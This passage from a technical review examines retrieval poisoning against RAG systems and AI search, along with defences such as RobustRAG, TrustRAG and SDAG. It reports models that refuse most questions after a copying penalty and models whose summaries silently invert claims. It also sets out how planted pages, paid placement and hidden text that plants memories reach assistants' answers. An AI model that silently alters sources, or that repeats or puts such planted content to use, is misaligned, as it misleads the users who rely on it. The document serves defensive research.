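| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every trained version earned a higher reward than the untrained model but gave fewer of the expected answers. Without a copying penalty, the model wrote very short answers made mostly of copied text. Adding the penalty stopped this, but the model then declined to answer most questions.

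Part of the problem is that GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a copied sentence can be reinforced because the sentences around it are good. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones that the model wrote itself, so it barely distinguishes between them.

The team's alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and it adds something to the question. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words fall in verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages. The checker tests whether a sentence adds anything by comparing it with the question alone. For example, "The song was released" earns no credit in reply to a question about a song. The method then compares each sentence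 with every other sentence generated for that question.

Across four models and five datasets, this training reduced the share of unsupported sentences among those that the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported ones per answer by 46%. Qwen3.5 9B copied 22% of its words, down from 28%, and almost stopped refusing. Human annotators found 24.8% of sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsupported after training, down from 33.2%.

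Pham and colleagues used ordinary question-answering datasets and planted no false passages, so any conclusion about poisoned text from their results is an inference. A model that has learned to copy from accurate passages would probably copy a planted one too, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. The 92.8% that Long and colleagues report is consistent with this, but their training included false passages, so copying alone may not explain it.

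The new credit rule would not fix the problem either. It would give no credit for copying the honey seller's sentence word for word, but it would give credit for the paraphrase "Parents can introduce honey halfway through the first year", because the planted page supports it.

### Instruction tuning and the user's text

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, may also change which text the model believes. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They measured how often the model switched to that answer when the paragraph was in the user's turn and when it was in the assistant's.

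Before instruction tuning, all four open models switched more often when the paragraph came from the assistant. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 7B switched more often when it came from the user. Putting the paragraph in its own user message, rather than in the same message as the question, raised the switching rate by five to eight points for most models and by 22 for Mistral 7B.

This could matter for RAG, because many systems put retrieved passages in the user's message. A model that has learned to favour the user's text may then also favour a stranger's web page to some extent. But Han and colleagues didn't test retrieval, and their open models were small. Their clearest finding is about whose text a model favours, and it doesn't establish that tuning makes models more likely to accept false information overall. A warning about misinformation in the system prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini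 switch less often but had no significant effect on the four open models.

### Summaries that quietly change the claim

Other kinds of training seem to make models less likely to repeat false text. To measure this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair share a template that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one makes a claim that models accept and the other a claim that they reject. On factual topics, one claim is true and the other is false. Political and moral topics, on which models have no firm belief, served as a control.

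The team asked 22 checkpoints, saved versions of models from different stages of training, to summarise the documents. When asked directly for a summary, every checkpoint produced a smaller share of faithful summaries for claims it rejected than for claims it accepted, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The gap was close to zero on the control topics.

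Claude often refused to summarise false claims on safety topics, such as health misinformation, while other models softened the wording. In the worst failure, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, the summary states the opposite of the document without mentioning the change. On safety topics, Tulu 3 70B did this 6.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 46.9% of the time after DPO.

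Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data penalise summaries that repeat harmful claims. When they rebuilt the data to prefer faithful summaries and repeated the DPO stage on a smaller model, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, so its size depends partly on what developers reward.

The gap also appears in tasks other than summarization. When asked for a one-sentence answer from the document, the 19 open checkpoints had an average gap of 30.6 points on safety topics and 9.5 on factual and mathematical ones. When asked whether the document entailed the claim, they had gaps of 33.0 and 13.2 points, respectively.

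Many groundedness checks use the same entailment task. A check built on one of these models might therefore wrongly label "six months" as unsupported by a planted page and reject the false answer, which would help the parent. But these tests didn't cover groundedness checks, and the models altered claims only when they had a firm belief of their own, which is unlikely for obscure facts.

### Reporting a source and answering a question

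Zahraei and colleagues count silent correction as a failure because a summary is supposed to convey what the document says. A doctor's notes should record the symptoms a patient reported, even if they don't fit medical knowledge. Someone who wants a summary of a misleading article so they can rebut it needs the summary to include the misleading claims. Similarly, if an operator uses a model to check retrieved pages for false claims and the model silently corrects them, the operator won't find the poisoned page.

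Models can also mistake true claims for false ones. When Claude Sonnet had to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it should have accepted. It often treated correct but surprising claims as suspect. A model trained to resist retrieved passages could also reject new findings.

The opposing argument starts from what the user wants to know. A parent who asks when a baby can eat honey wants a safe age, and the retrieved pages are only a means of finding it, so repeating the honey seller's age is a failure even if the page supports it. Zahraei and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They limit their criterion to requests to report a source, and agree that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach, which is a request for advice, like the honey question.

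The two positions are therefore compatible when the task is clear. A model asked what age a page gives for feeding a baby honey should answer six months if the page says so, but a model asked when a baby can eat honey should answer twelve months. FaithEval makes the task unclear because its questions are about the world, such as why branches float, but its prompts restrict the model to answering from the passage. RAG systems often do the same, in a prompt the user never sees.

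An answer can satisfy both standards by reporting what the source says and then disclosing that it appears to be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes: "The page says honey is safe from six months. Separately, this appears to be false: medical advice is to wait until twelve months." The parent gets an accurate report of the source and the correct age. Zahraei and colleagues would count this as faithful, because they accept an accurate report followed by a separate disclaimer. "The page falsely claims" would fail because it mixes the model's verdict into the report, and changing "confirmed" to "claims" would fail because it weakens the source's claim. The honey answer could also earn a point under FaithEval's scoring, which accepts any response that mentions the passage's answer, although the prompt discourages adding anything else.

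In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict between the passage and the model's prior knowledge. For Gemini and the two open models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the justification shown to the user. Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though some still adopted the false one.

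In realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high. A correction is more useful if the user can tell which statements come from the document and which from the model, and can check them. Luo and colleagues also scored responses on this.

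A reward for supported sentences could train a model to stop telling readers that a source is wrong. The answer "Honey is safe from six months" gets the full reward of 1 if the planted page is the only source. An answer that reports the page's claim in one sentence and corrects it in another gets 0.5, because no passage supports the correction. Instructions can have a similar effect. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Gemma 3 12B had often been faithful by restating a claim and adding a disclaimer, and under the new prompt its faithfulness on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points. A fairer scoring rule would check the report against the page, and the correction against a medical source that the attacker can't edit.

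## Cases from deployed search engines and assistants

For most questions, consumer AI search has no reference source that outsiders can't alter. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and similar products search the web, where anyone can publish, then write an answer with links to the pages behind it. Researchers and journalists have tested these products from the outside, some by planting their own pages and others by asking about propaganda that was already online.

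### Who gets cited on politics

For *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) collected 3,861 answers in May 2026 from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search switched on. They asked where five US and eight Japanese political parties stood on subjects such as economic regulation. They then sorted the cited pages by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there, rating social platforms and privately owned sites as easy, news organisations and companies as harder, and universities and governments as hardest. They put the party's own websites in a separate group and its rivals' websites in another.

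GPT-5 took 67% of its US citations and 83% of its Japanese ones from the party's own sites, and at most 0.1% from the easy group. Gemini took 13% of its US citations and 17% of its Japanese ones from the easy group. Claude relied most on news and company sites for US parties. Telling the models about the user's political views and knowledge made almost no difference.

Mochizuki and Noguchi measured how closely an answer followed a cited page by comparing every sentence in the answer with every sentence on the page and keeping the highest similarity score. The table gives the US results. A close match means that at least one sentence in the answer was nearly a paraphrase of one on the page.

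| Model | Citations to the party's own sites: Republicans | Other four parties | Citations with a close match: Republicans | Other four parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% | 28% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% | 33% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% | 30% | 39% |

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to poisoning. But the US comparison sets one party against four, three of them small, so it can't separate the effect of being in power from the effect of getting a lot of press coverage.

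Mochizuki and Noguchi also found that the closest matches tended to come from the parties' own sites. In Japan, those sites supplied 42% of GPT-5's weakest matches and 89% of its closest ones. Pages that are easy to add text to seem to shape the wording of answers less, which is mildly reassuring. However, the score measures only resemblance, which can be high even when two sentences differ by a number or a "not". An attacker would also write a page to answer the question directly, which most web pages don't do. The study planted no text, so its results describe where an attacker could insert some and don't show that anyone has.

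### Ordinary posts that reached the answers

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) listed the sites that ten AI-search products cite, then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms connected with those sites to test how easily outsiders could post. On 15 of them, both opening an account and posting were easy or moderately easy, and 18 platforms reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms because it restricts new accounts and its communities delete posts freely.

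In April 2026 the team published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive phrases or figures that the team could recognise later. Over the next seven days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

Those figures include days before a search product had found the articles. The next table counts only answers from the day a product first cited an article on the topic.

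| Topic | Cited a planted article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

A citation to a planted page is weak evidence that the answer repeated the planted claim. Over the week, 176 answers cited an article and 75 repeated a marker, so at least 101 of the citing answers contained no marker, though they may have repeated something else from the page. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a marker.

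Which pages an assistant cites also depends on the subject of the question. ChatGPT cited the planted articles in 7 of 20 answers about the invented concept, which only its inventor had written about. GPT-5 almost never cited easily written pages about party policy, where official party websites were also available.

Vendors sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid $14 to promote an invented research topic through a vendor of "generative engine optimization", a service that promises visibility in AI answers. The vendor put 13 posts on five platforms. Within an hour, one AI-search product had cited one of the posts and repeated markers that were absent from its answers before the purchase. One purchase isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows how little money and skill an attacker may need.

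### Questions that only the planted page answers

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, chose data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. They published 56 web pages, each making an invented claim about a different subject, and questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. One page attributed the supposed popularity of red paint on small aircraft to a fictitious "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". The matching question was written as if by a visitor to the Singapore Airshow who wanted to know why so many small planes were red.

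The planted page turned up in 31% of tests. In 28.6%, the answer used its content and linked to it. The chatbots gave a warning for only 26.8% of the planted content they used, and asking sceptically helped only slightly.

Getting a page into a search engine seems to have been the main obstacle. The team put 41 pages on an established site or on new sites submitted to Google by hand, and left search engines to discover the other 15. The success rate for the 41 was 42.3%. Those pages account for practically all the successes (0.423 × 41/56 = 0.31), so the other 15 must have almost never appeared.

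Guerra and colleagues illustrate the danger with a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child, when the only pages about it come from someone promoting the product. This is the honey question without the hospital's page, so a false answer would pass every rule in the product manuals. But the parent has to ask about Ulvexa by name, and the experiment didn't test whether parents would do so. Asking which supplements are safe for children would bring up far more competing pages.

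### The Pravda network

The largest body of evidence on propaganda concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. One estimate put its output at 3.6 million articles a year, yet its English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argues in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's real audience is AI systems. It asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories.

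Six chatbots repeated a false claim when asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He had not banned the app, which was never available in Ukraine. One chatbot said the ban was reportedly a reaction to posts critical of Zelensky, and cited three Pravda articles. The headlines alone supported both the ban and the reason for it, so a groundedness check given those articles would probably have passed the answer.

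Another chatbot, when asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, began its answer with "According to an article on Pravda EN dated February 20, 2025". Rashkin and colleagues proposed a test of attribution with nearly the same wording, and the answer passes it even though the video behind the story was staged.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used some designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as doubtful. NewsGuard says that a third of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and that it counted a false claim repeated with a caveat as misinformation.

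In an April 2025 test of four chatbots, 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to planted Pravda pages appeared in 34 answers, but only four answers, about 1% of the total, used them to support the claim. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a different choice of questions could change the 1% figure a lot.

Most of the other 30 answers warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but a third presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard also found a chatbot that correctly denied a story about the closure of a US base in Greece while listing three Pravda articles among its sources. Counting citations without reading the answers would not separate these cases from endorsements.

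Nearly all the links in Alyukov and colleagues' test came up for narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids rather than to a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots. The distinction makes little difference to the groundedness problem, because propaganda that fills a void reaches the answer for lack of other sources, whether or not the propagandist planned it.

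The Pravda network's claims can also reach a chatbot through a more reputable site, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. An answer that cited one of those articles would look well supported, and a blocklist of Pravda domains wouldn't catch it.

More recent audits cover false news in general. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. The claims tested change from one audit to the next, so these rates are a poor guide to whether the products are improving.

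NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false claims, but Microsoft Bing failed to debunk most of the claims for which it produced a summary.

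In another of the chatbot failures, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites and state media had spread a video impersonating it. NPR doesn't identify the page Meta AI used, but any page that repeated the false attribution would support the answer. Meta AI did say that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph. A user who stopped reading before then would have seen only a false claim attributed to a reputable magazine.

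### False facts that an assistant remembers

In all these cases the product had to find the planted page again for each question, but an assistant that saves notes for later conversations needs to read it only once. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a scenario devised by the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text. The text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider and adds that assistants should always recommend it. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant sends them to ABC.

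The company and the cancelled flight are fictional. TechRadar reports that similar attacks have worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but gives no details of what the attackers planted or how the assistants answered. At least the first step resembles Greshake and colleagues' 2023 attack on Bing's chatbot, which used hidden text. In a laboratory test under idealised conditions, attackers planted false memories in most attempts by sending only ordinary queries.

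The travel advice could pass or fail a groundedness check, depending on what the operator includes in the grounding source. If the source includes saved memories, the note about ABC supports the recommendation and the answer passes. If it includes only pages retrieved that day, the recommendation may fail for lack of support. Answers based on the user's real preferences, such as a favourite airline, could fail for the same reason, so an operator would have good reason to include the memories. The answer can't cite the original page unless the assistant also saved its address, and the attacker may have deleted the page by then. Forcepoint recommends storing the origin of every memory with it.

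### Whether a check approved the answers

None of these cases show whether a groundedness check was running, because the testers saw only what an ordinary user sees. When NPR asked Microsoft about its results, the company replied that its AI services' answers were grounded in search results. This describes where the text came from, so it would be equally true of an answer copied from a planted page. It also doesn't show whether Bing uses anything like the groundedness service that Microsoft sells to developers.

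NPR also mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. A strict check of every claim against those pages should have removed most of the unsupported claims. Google may have no such check, run a lenient one, or compare the summary with more pages than it cites. Google replied to the research that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

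Missing answers are just as hard to interpret. In NPR's test, Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. A check could have blocked the others, or the search engines might never have tried to write them. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and a user couldn't distinguish this from the other two cases. An outside tester can catch a product repeating planted text, but can't tell when a check has blocked a true answer for contradicting a planted page, because the tester sees only that the answer is missing.

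These tests also don't show how often ordinary users meet planted text. The testers chose questions to match false claims they already knew about, and Google told NPR that such queries are "rare" and unrepresentative. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help to show how common such queries are. To show whether groundedness checks approve the answers, the companies would also have to release the groundedness scores and the pages behind each answer.

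## Trials of defences that combine groundedness with other checks

Researchers have proposed defences against planted text at every stage, from when a document enters the collection to when a user reports a wrong answer. Several work well in trials, but almost none of the trials included groundedness checks.

### Who can write to the collection

The most direct defence is to keep poisoned documents from being retrieved. A company can restrict who adds or edits documents, record where each one came from, and make the retriever skip anything from an unapproved source. One researcher tested filtering by origin as part of a three-layer defence for an assistant on UK building regulations. With the defences on, some attacks had a success rate of zero. The researcher attributes these zeros to the origin filter and to refusals, not to detecting false content.

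The filter also missed poisoned text that reached the prompt through short descriptions of entities and relationships. LightRAG, the software behind the assistant, compiles these descriptions from the documents and gives them to the model along with passages from the documents, but no layer inspected the descriptions. He recommends recording the origin of each description as well, much as Forcepoint recommends for an assistant's saved memories.

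Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe AuditKIT, a library for testing language models and agents, in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. They point out that a bank's assistant can give a grounded answer from a document that is out of date or that the customer has no right to see. AuditKIT therefore compares the retrieved documents with a dated snapshot of the collection. Its freshness check fails if a newer document had already replaced a retrieved one, and its access check fails if a document belongs to another client or is outside the user's permissions. If the information needed for a check is missing, AuditKIT reports "unknown" instead of a score.

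The freshness check would catch the old childcare manual if someone had marked it as replaced, but not the honey seller's page, which could be the newest in the collection. Planted text could even make the check flag a true document. If the collection recorded the fictitious 2026 amendment in He's thesis as replacing the 2019 rule, the check would accept the amendment and flag the genuine rule as out of date.

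AuditKIT's access check covers who may read a document but not who may write one, so it passes a poisoned page that an attacker has planted in a public wiki. AuditKIT can also score faithfulness, so a team could run all these checks on the same answers. But Arora and colleagues didn't try the source checks on poisoned text. Their one case study of retrieval quality compared two retrievers on six questions.

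### Screening passages for instructions

A screening model can read the retrieved passages before the answering model does and remove any that contain instructions. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) argues that the screener should read each passage together with the question. Attackers write planted text to rank highly for a particular question, and the text doesn't need to contain an obvious phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

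*ShieldRAG* (2026) uses prompts for the same purpose. One prompt tells a model to ignore documents with manipulative instructions, fixed response formats or "direct answers without context", and to extract reliable facts from the rest. Another tells the answering model that the external information may be untrustworthy. On the honey question, these rules could help the attacker, because the hospital's sentence "Do not give honey to babies under twelve months" is close to a direct answer without context, while an attacker can easily surround "six months" with plausible explanation. The extraction prompt also favours consistent information, which helps an attacker who wrote most of the passages.

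These methods are better suited to planted instructions than to planted claims, as are the Trust Index's poison detector and the Bedrock setting that screens grounding sources.

Some filters check for signs of how the attacker built the text, such as the join between the two parts of a *PoisonedRAG* passage. The system in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of each half, meaning how unpredictable its words are to a language model. It retrieves more passages than it needs, then removes those whose halves differ unusually in perplexity, those with an unusually unpredictable half, and those that match the question too closely.

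Cheng and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for this method, but it assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the remaining passages are clean. This assumption would fail if the clean passages covered only the sugar content of honey.

### Five passages and a vote

Some defences check how many sources support an answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which is designed so that one planted passage can affect only one of several separate answers. By default, the system gives the model one passage at a time, and the model replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. For open questions, it counts the keywords in the answers, drops the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without seeing the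 passages.

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the honey question, and a model that reads them all together answers "six months". The table compares three ways of handling that answer. The pooled check passes it if any passage supports it. The per-source check compares it with each passage separately. The vote discards it and collects a new answer from each passage.

| Retrieved passages | Pooled check on "six months" | Per-source check on "six months" | Majority vote |
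|---|---|---|---|
| Four give twelve months, one is planted | Passes | One supports, four contradict | "Twelve months", 4 to 1 |
| Two give twelve months, three are planted | Passes | Three support, two contradict | "Six months", 3 to 2 |
| Four don't mention an age, one is planted | Passes | One supports, none contradicts | "Six months", 1 to 0 |

When one of five passages is planted and the other four give the right age, the per-source check shows that the false answer depends on a single page, and that answer loses the vote. The false answer wins the vote when three passages are planted. It also wins when only the planted passage mentions an age, even though the other four are clean.

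The correct answer is guaranteed to win the vote, whatever the attacker writes, if its lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted passages. If every clean passage gives twelve months, the lead is four with one planted passage and three with two, so the answer is safe. With three planted passages the lead is two, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Xiang and colleagues calculated that, when one passage in ten was planted, RobustRAG's guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice test questions and 26% to 38% of those needing short written answers. RobustRAG did better against the attacks they ran, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. With five of the ten passages planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

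They argue that a defence can succeed only if useful clean passages outnumber planted ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. They expect planted pages to be a small minority in web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results, but the experiments on data voids found exceptions.

The settings also have to match the number of passages. For short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword that appears in at least μ answers, where

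μ = min(0.2n, 3)

and n is the number of passages that produced an answer. When all ten passages produce one, μ is 2, so a keyword from a single planted passage disappears. When five do, μ is 1 and every keyword survives. The model would then receive both "six months" and "twelve months" in an alphabetical list without counts. Someone who copied the published settings into a five-passage system would therefore lose most of the protection, even with only one planted passage.

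A strict check that counts supporting sources would also reject correct answers to questions that require facts from two documents, because no single passage supports the answer. RobustRAG has a similar weakness, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. They report little loss of accuracy on clean documents in their short-answer tests. But Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on clean documents from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA, where many questions combine documents, and from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions.

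Finally, the vote treats every page as an independent witness. A honey seller who posts the same claim on three websites gets three votes.

### Filtering, then asking the model what it knows

Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, tries to handle cases where most of the retrieved passages are planted. It first sorts the passages into two groups by their embeddings. Passages that an attacker generates for the same question and answer tend to be very similar, so the system removes a group whose embeddings are suspiciously close together. It also measures how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding clean passages grouped with a planted one.

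The model then writes down information about the question from its training and compares this with the remaining passages. It groups consistent information, drops what seems irrelevant or malicious, and chooses whether to answer from its training or from the documents.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG's filter alone | Full TrustRAG |
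|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one passage) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

The filter worked much better against two or more planted passages than against one, because a single passage has no near-copies to be grouped with. The comparison with model memory makes up for much of this weakness. Zhou and colleagues also varied the style and reasoning of the planted passages to make them less alike, and TrustRAG kept attack success at 9% or below in that test.

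TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly when all the passages were planted. Those answers presumably came from the model's memory, and Llama could answer 70% of the questions without any documents. The results therefore apply to facts that the model often knows. Memory would help TrustRAG much less with questions about a small clinic's opening hours or last week's news.

Astute RAG also compares documents with the model's memory. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), it has the model write its own passages, labels each passage as internal or external, and repeatedly merges those that agree. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues on Natural Questions, attacks against it succeeded 11% of the time with one planted passage and 29% of the time when all the retrieved passages were planted.

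*ConflictRAG* (2026) looks for disagreement among the retrieved documents and then estimates which sources are more credible. It detected conflicts with 90.8% accuracy. It would detect no conflict if planted passages filled the context and agreed with one another.

### Keeping documents apart inside the model

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, present SDAG, a method that blocks attention between different documents. In an ordinary model, each word's internal representation can draw on all the words before it, so if the honey seller's page comes before the hospital's page in the prompt, it can alter how the model represents the hospital's text. With SDAG, the question and answer, which come after the documents, can still draw on all of them.

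Dekel and colleagues compared SDAG with RAGDefender, a filter that relies on similarities between documents, and also combined the two. They tested Llama 8B on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each cell in the table gives the share of responses containing the attacker's answer, followed by the share containing the correct answer.

| Planted passages | No defence | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
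|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% / 33% | 17% / 37% | 33% / 28% | 17% / 31% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% / 25% | 39% / 23% | 19% / 35% | 16% / 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% / 20% | 43% / 20% | 20% / 38% | 14% / 34% |

SDAG worked better than RAGDefender against one planted passage but worse against two or three. Using both gave the lowest attack success against several planted passages, but produced fewer correct answers than RAGDefender alone. Blocking an attack doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model can still give a wrong answer other than the attacker's.

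SDAG lowered accuracy on clean documents until the team briefly fine-tuned the model to work with the new attention pattern. The method requires control over the model's attention, so companies that rent a model through an API usually cannot use it. They usually cannot use the attention-based detector D-SCAN either.

SDAG leaves the planted page in the retrieved context, so a groundedness check can still find support there for "six months".

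### When preventing an attack doesn't protect the user

Attack success rates can hide harm that a defence causes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned passages with or without a defence. They kept the question, the attacker's answer and the model the same across all four. They used the *PoisonedRAG* method on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and gave Llama 3 8B five passages at a time.

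These records show which attacks a defence prevented and which it introduced. Let P be the share of poisoned questions where the defence removed the attacker's answer, and J the share where the answer appeared only with the defence on. The net benefit is

N = P − J

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others, so N was zero. Counting only the prevented attacks would have given 20 successes.

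A common way to isolate the effect of poisoning is to take how often the attacker's answer appears with poisoned passages and subtract how often it appears with clean ones. A defence's score is the amount by which it reduces this difference, which equals the fall in the poisoned rate plus any rise in the clean rate. A defence therefore scores better if it makes the attacker's answer more common when nothing is planted. TrustRAG scored 12 percentage points on HotpotQA, all of it because the attacker's answer appeared more often with clean passages.

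All these counts came from software that searched for the attacker's words. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases in which TrustRAG seemed to stop the answer from adopting the attacker's claim, but only 6 of the 20 in which it seemed to introduce the claim. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting it.

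They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table gives the number of endorsements per 100 questions.

| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 77 | 42 | 59 |
| Keyword counting from RobustRAG | 34 | 58 | 20 | 47 |
| Prompt urging caution | 61 | 76 | 55 | 65 |
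| TrustRAG | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

TrustRAG was now the strongest defence in every column, although it had looked useless against one planted passage on HotpotQA when software searched for words. The prompt urging caution increased endorsement from 35 to 61. *ShieldRAG*'s final prompt also warns the model about unreliable information, so it would be worth testing in the same way.

The judge was unsure about many answers, including 10 of TrustRAG's in the first column, so the number of endorsements could be higher. The judge and a person agreed in 64 of the 69 cases where both gave a clear verdict on endorsement. Dahal and Xiong adapted parts of RobustRAG and TrustRAG to a common system, so the results may differ from those of the original software.

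The study also tested two detectors that use retrieval scores. A passage written for one question often scores far above the clean passages, so the detectors look for an unusual gap or spread in the scores and make the system abstain when they find one. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, each detector intercepted 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, neither intercepted any of the 96 such responses. All five passages then matched the question closely, and there were no clean passages to compare them with.

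Dahal and Xiong set the detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. Even at a setting that allowed false alarms on 20%, none caught more than 4 of the 96. An operator who tested only one planted passage would have thought the defence was nearly perfect.

Filters also have to catch almost every planted passage. In all 96 cases with five planted passages, at least one could produce the attacker's answer on its own, so removing the other four would still have left enough to mislead the model.

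### Refusals and lost correct answers

When a retrieval-score detector intercepts an attack, the system refuses to answer. This keeps the false answer, "six months", from the parent, but it also withholds the correct one, "twelve months", even if the hospital's page is among the retrieved passages.

Dahal and Xiong ran the other defences on 200 clean questions from each dataset to measure the effect on ordinary users, and judged which correct answers remained. The table uses the answers that were correct without a defence as its baseline.

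| Dataset and defence | Correct without defence | Still correct | Lost | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, keyword counting | 87 | 59 | 5 | 23 |
| HotpotQA, cautious prompt | 87 | 65 | 5 | 17 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 87 | 20 | 5 | 62 |
| Natural Questions, keyword counting | 92 | 56 | 17 | 19 |
| Natural Questions, cautious prompt | 92 | 70 | 13 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 92 | 23 | 4 | 65 |

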